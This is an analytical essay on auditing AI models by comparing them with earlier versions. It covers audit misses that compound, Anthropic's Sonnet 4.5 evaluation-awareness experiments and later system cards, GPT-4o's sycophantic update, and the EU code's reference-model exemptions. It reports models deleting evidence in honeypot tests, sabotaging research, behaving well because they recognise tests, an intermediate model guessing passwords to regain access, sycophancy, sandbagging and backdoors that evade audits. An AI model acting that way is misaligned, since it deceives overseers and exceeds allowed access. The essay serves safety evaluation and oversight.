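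### Errors that accumulate over several updates

Suppose a developer updates a model five times, each update makes one harmful change, and each comparison catches 90% of such changes. If the comparisons succeed or fail independently, the chance that they catch all five is

$$0.9^5\approx 59\%$$

There is a 41% chance that at least one harmful change gets through. Over ten updates, the chance of catching every harmful change falls to 35%. To have a 95% chance of catching them all over five updates, each comparison would have to catch about 99% of harmful changes.

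A missed change becomes part of the next reference model, so later comparisons with that reference won't show it. The auditor can check for each change a second time by also comparing the final version with the original. If this comparison catches 90% of the changes, independently of the earlier comparisons, only 1% of changes are missed both times, and the chance of catching all five rises to about 95%. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because an auditor who uses the same method again is likely to miss the same kinds of change, such as a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the test prompts.

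### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used internal comparisons in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports tests run before the model's release. One test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of them and Sonnet 4.5 on none. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

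To see what had changed during training, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model saved partway through post-training. They checked that the autoencoder worked about as well on other versions, then used it to compare an early version with the final one. For each set of prompts, they ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose.

Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten largest increases on tests of misalignment. The latent for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on the honeypots. The researchers measured only the prompts in the honeypots, so the increase couldn't reflect the model's own remarks about being tested. Activations on ordinary pretraining documents hardly changed. Many of the other large increases concerned formatting, such as colons in data files, so someone still had to read the list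 and decide what mattered.

The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness, one at a time. Four were latents from this comparison, and the rest came from other methods. Every suppression made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave on up to 8% or 9% of the honeypots. Suppressing ten random latents caused no misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate rose from zero to a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4, and stayed at zero on a test about financial crimes.

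These results support the conclusion that greater evaluation awareness probably caused part of the improvement since the early version. They also support the claim that Sonnet 4.5 sabotages research less than Sonnet 4 does, even with awareness suppressed. On the honeypots, the evidence for an improvement that doesn't depend on awareness is weaker, because 9% and 11% are hard to tell apart with only 100 prompts. The suppression may also have been incomplete, and Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness with ethical behaviour.

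Anthropic also drew an absolute conclusion, calling the results positive signs that the model is "genuinely fairly aligned". That conclusion needs more support. Even without suppression, zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% on similar prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests is unlikely to be enough, and calls for more realistic tests.

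The researchers used a second technique, logit diff amplification, to make rare differences easier to see. They generated text from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{amp}}=\ell_B+\alpha(\ell_B-\ell_A)$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two models' scores for the next token and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the odds of the one that begins a harmful answer are 1 to 1,000 in A and 1 to 100 in B. Setting $\alpha=1$ multiplies the odds by ten again, to 1 to 10, so an answer that B gives about 1% of the time appears about 9% of the time.

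Exaggerating the differences between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model remark on testing more often. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to training against sycophancy. The resulting model is neither Sonnet 4 nor Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor has to check whether Sonnet 4.5 itself ever shows these behaviours.

### Conclusions in later system cards

Anthropic's later system cards combine comparative and absolute conclusions, sometimes in the same sentence.

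| Model | Conclusion | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Best-aligned model Anthropic had trained | Comparative |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Misalignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier models | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Capabilities do not go beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model | Comparative |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, with no more concerning alignment properties | Comparative |
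| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Misalignment risk very low | Absolute |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Misalignment risk low rather than very low | Absolute |

For Opus 5, Anthropic based its absolute conclusion largely on comparative ones. Opus 5 was not more capable than Fable 5 and didn't seem to have worse tendencies, so Anthropic considered the risk no higher than in its earlier assessments. The argument started from an absolute assessment, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which sets out a threat model and specific ways a misaligned model might cause harm.

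A model that is "not more capable overall" than another can still differ from it in particular skills. In one test of attacks on a browser engine, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. On a hard task that involved speeding up language model training, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one.

Anthropic also used different reference models for different properties. It compared Opus 5's overall capability with Fable 5's, its ability to act undetected with Mythos Preview's, and its behaviour in alignment tests with that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. But in each respect, a model can be no worse than some earlier model and still be riskier overall than all of them. Suppose risk is capability multiplied by the tendency to misbehave. One old model scores 9 for capability and 1 for tendency to misbehave,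 so its risk is 9. Another scores 5 and 3, so its risk is 15. A new model that scores 8 and 3 exceeds neither old maximum, but its risk is 24.

Some of the evidence didn't depend on a comparison with the reference model. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 during internal use and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. In one case, an intermediate version tried to log back in to a service by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception, but this monitoring covers only behaviour that the monitors can detect.

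Several releases used the Mythos Preview assessment as a starting point. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Opus 4.8 card as calling alignment risk "unchanged" from that assessment and the Opus 4.7 card. The Opus 5 card made the same claim, citing the Mythos Preview assessment and the Fable 5 card. The LessWrong post objects that the true risk may keep rising until something goes wrong, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

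In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", saying that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The disclosures were new evidence about how models had behaved, and Anthropic did not attribute the change to a difference between Fable 5.1 and its predecessors. A developer can compare each model with earlier ones flawlessly and still have to make this kind of correction, because if the original assessment was too optimistic, so were the later ones that relied on it.

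### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with the previous version might have revealed the change before release. This is conjecture, since Anthropic's researchers worked with open models and didn't run the comparison.

There is some reason to think it would have worked, because sycophancy affects ordinary conversations and the change would have been easier to find than a rare backdoor. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several latents for factual explanation became more active on a test of sycophancy, while other tests showed the model becoming less sycophantic. But the researchers used prompts written to elicit sycophancy, so they already knew what to look for.

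The method Anthropic proposed, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, may also have been a poor choice because it has difficulty comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Even with a better method, someone would have had to recognise the change as harmful, and a latent for warmth or encouragement could easily have looked like an improvement. The comparison would also have shown only the increase in sycophancy, not how sycophantic GPT-4o already was.

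### The EU's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows developers to rely on comparisons under certain conditions. The code is voluntary, and signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

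The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models and "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, and loss of human control. It normally requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Zacherl (2025) writes in *Code of Practice* that the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

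The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) relaxes some duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer then doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation for the risk in question or publish a summary of its report on the model. The conditions for these exemptions correspond fairly closely to the three premises.

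| Premise | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| The reference is safe | The reference has passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has the report, or it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. |
| The comparison would catch harmful changes | The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There are no known differences that could foreseeably raise it materially. |
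| No harmful combinations | The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. |

The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any model on which the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A developer would therefore find it hard to use a competitor's closed model as a reference. But a developer can have a model's parameters without understanding what the model represents, so the assumption is generous even for the developer's own models.

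A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the full assessment. The engineering principle described earlier is stricter, because the older system must still qualify for approval today. The code does require that there be no reasonable grounds for concern, which helps, but an absence of known problems is weaker evidence than a completed assessment.

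The "no known differences" condition has a similar weakness, because a developer who looks less closely will know of fewer differences. The code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information, but it doesn't specifically require anyone to compare the models' internals. Low benchmark scores could also be misleading if a model deliberately underperformed, although the code requires developers to use testing methods that reduce this risk.

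A comparison is only as reliable as its reference, so if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the requirements it had avoided. A revision like Anthropic's, from "very low" to "low", wouldn't necessarily trigger this rule, because the code's test is whether the risk is acceptable.

The appendix on reference models doesn't specify whether a model that used these exemptions can later serve as a reference model. If it can, the minor gains in capability that the code permits could add up over successive models, just as small changes in behaviour can.

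### Comparison as a way to direct attention

Anthropic describes its crosscoder as a "high-recall screening tool", meaning that it should miss few important differences even if it returns many unimportant ones. On this view, a comparison shows auditors where to look, and they rely on other evidence to decide whether the model is safe.

This is a good defence when a comparison finds something. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, the rising activations led the researchers to run suppression experiments, which showed that a reassuring test result was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They needed neither a complete list of features nor proof that Sonnet 4 was safe.

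The defence is weaker when a comparison finds nothing. Anthropic compares the auditor to an editor who checks only the new entries in an encyclopedia, on the assumption that only they can contain new errors. But a new entry can make an old one wrong. If the old edition had an entry only for Mercury the planet and the new edition adds one for the metal, readers who follow an old cross-reference to "Mercury" may turn to the wrong entry, although the cross-reference itself hasn't changed. An editor who checks only new entries also needs a reason to trust the previous edition.

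Directing attention to changes usually means spending less time on everything else. Suppose an auditor with a fixed budget would catch 50% of all problems by examining the whole model. With a comparison to guide the work, the auditor catches 80% of new problems but only 30% of inherited ones. If $w$ is the share of problems that are new, the comparison helps when

$$0.8w+0.3(1-w)>0.5$$

which means that $w$ must be above 40%. For a small update to a thoroughly tested model, most of the remaining problems may be old ones that earlier tests missed, and the auditor would then do better to examine the whole model.

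Developers and regulators already use comparisons to decide which tests to skip. Anthropic's policy at the time of Sonnet 4.5 required no further testing of a model that wasn't "notably more capable", although Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 extensively anyway. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic says it may omit its most demanding studies for models that don't push the frontier of capability. The EU's code waives external evaluation for models that are similarly safe or safer. These exemptions may save a lot of unnecessary work, but they use the comparison as evidence of safety. A developer who relies on an exemption needs all three premises, because the skipped tests would have provided some of the other evidence that the model is safe.
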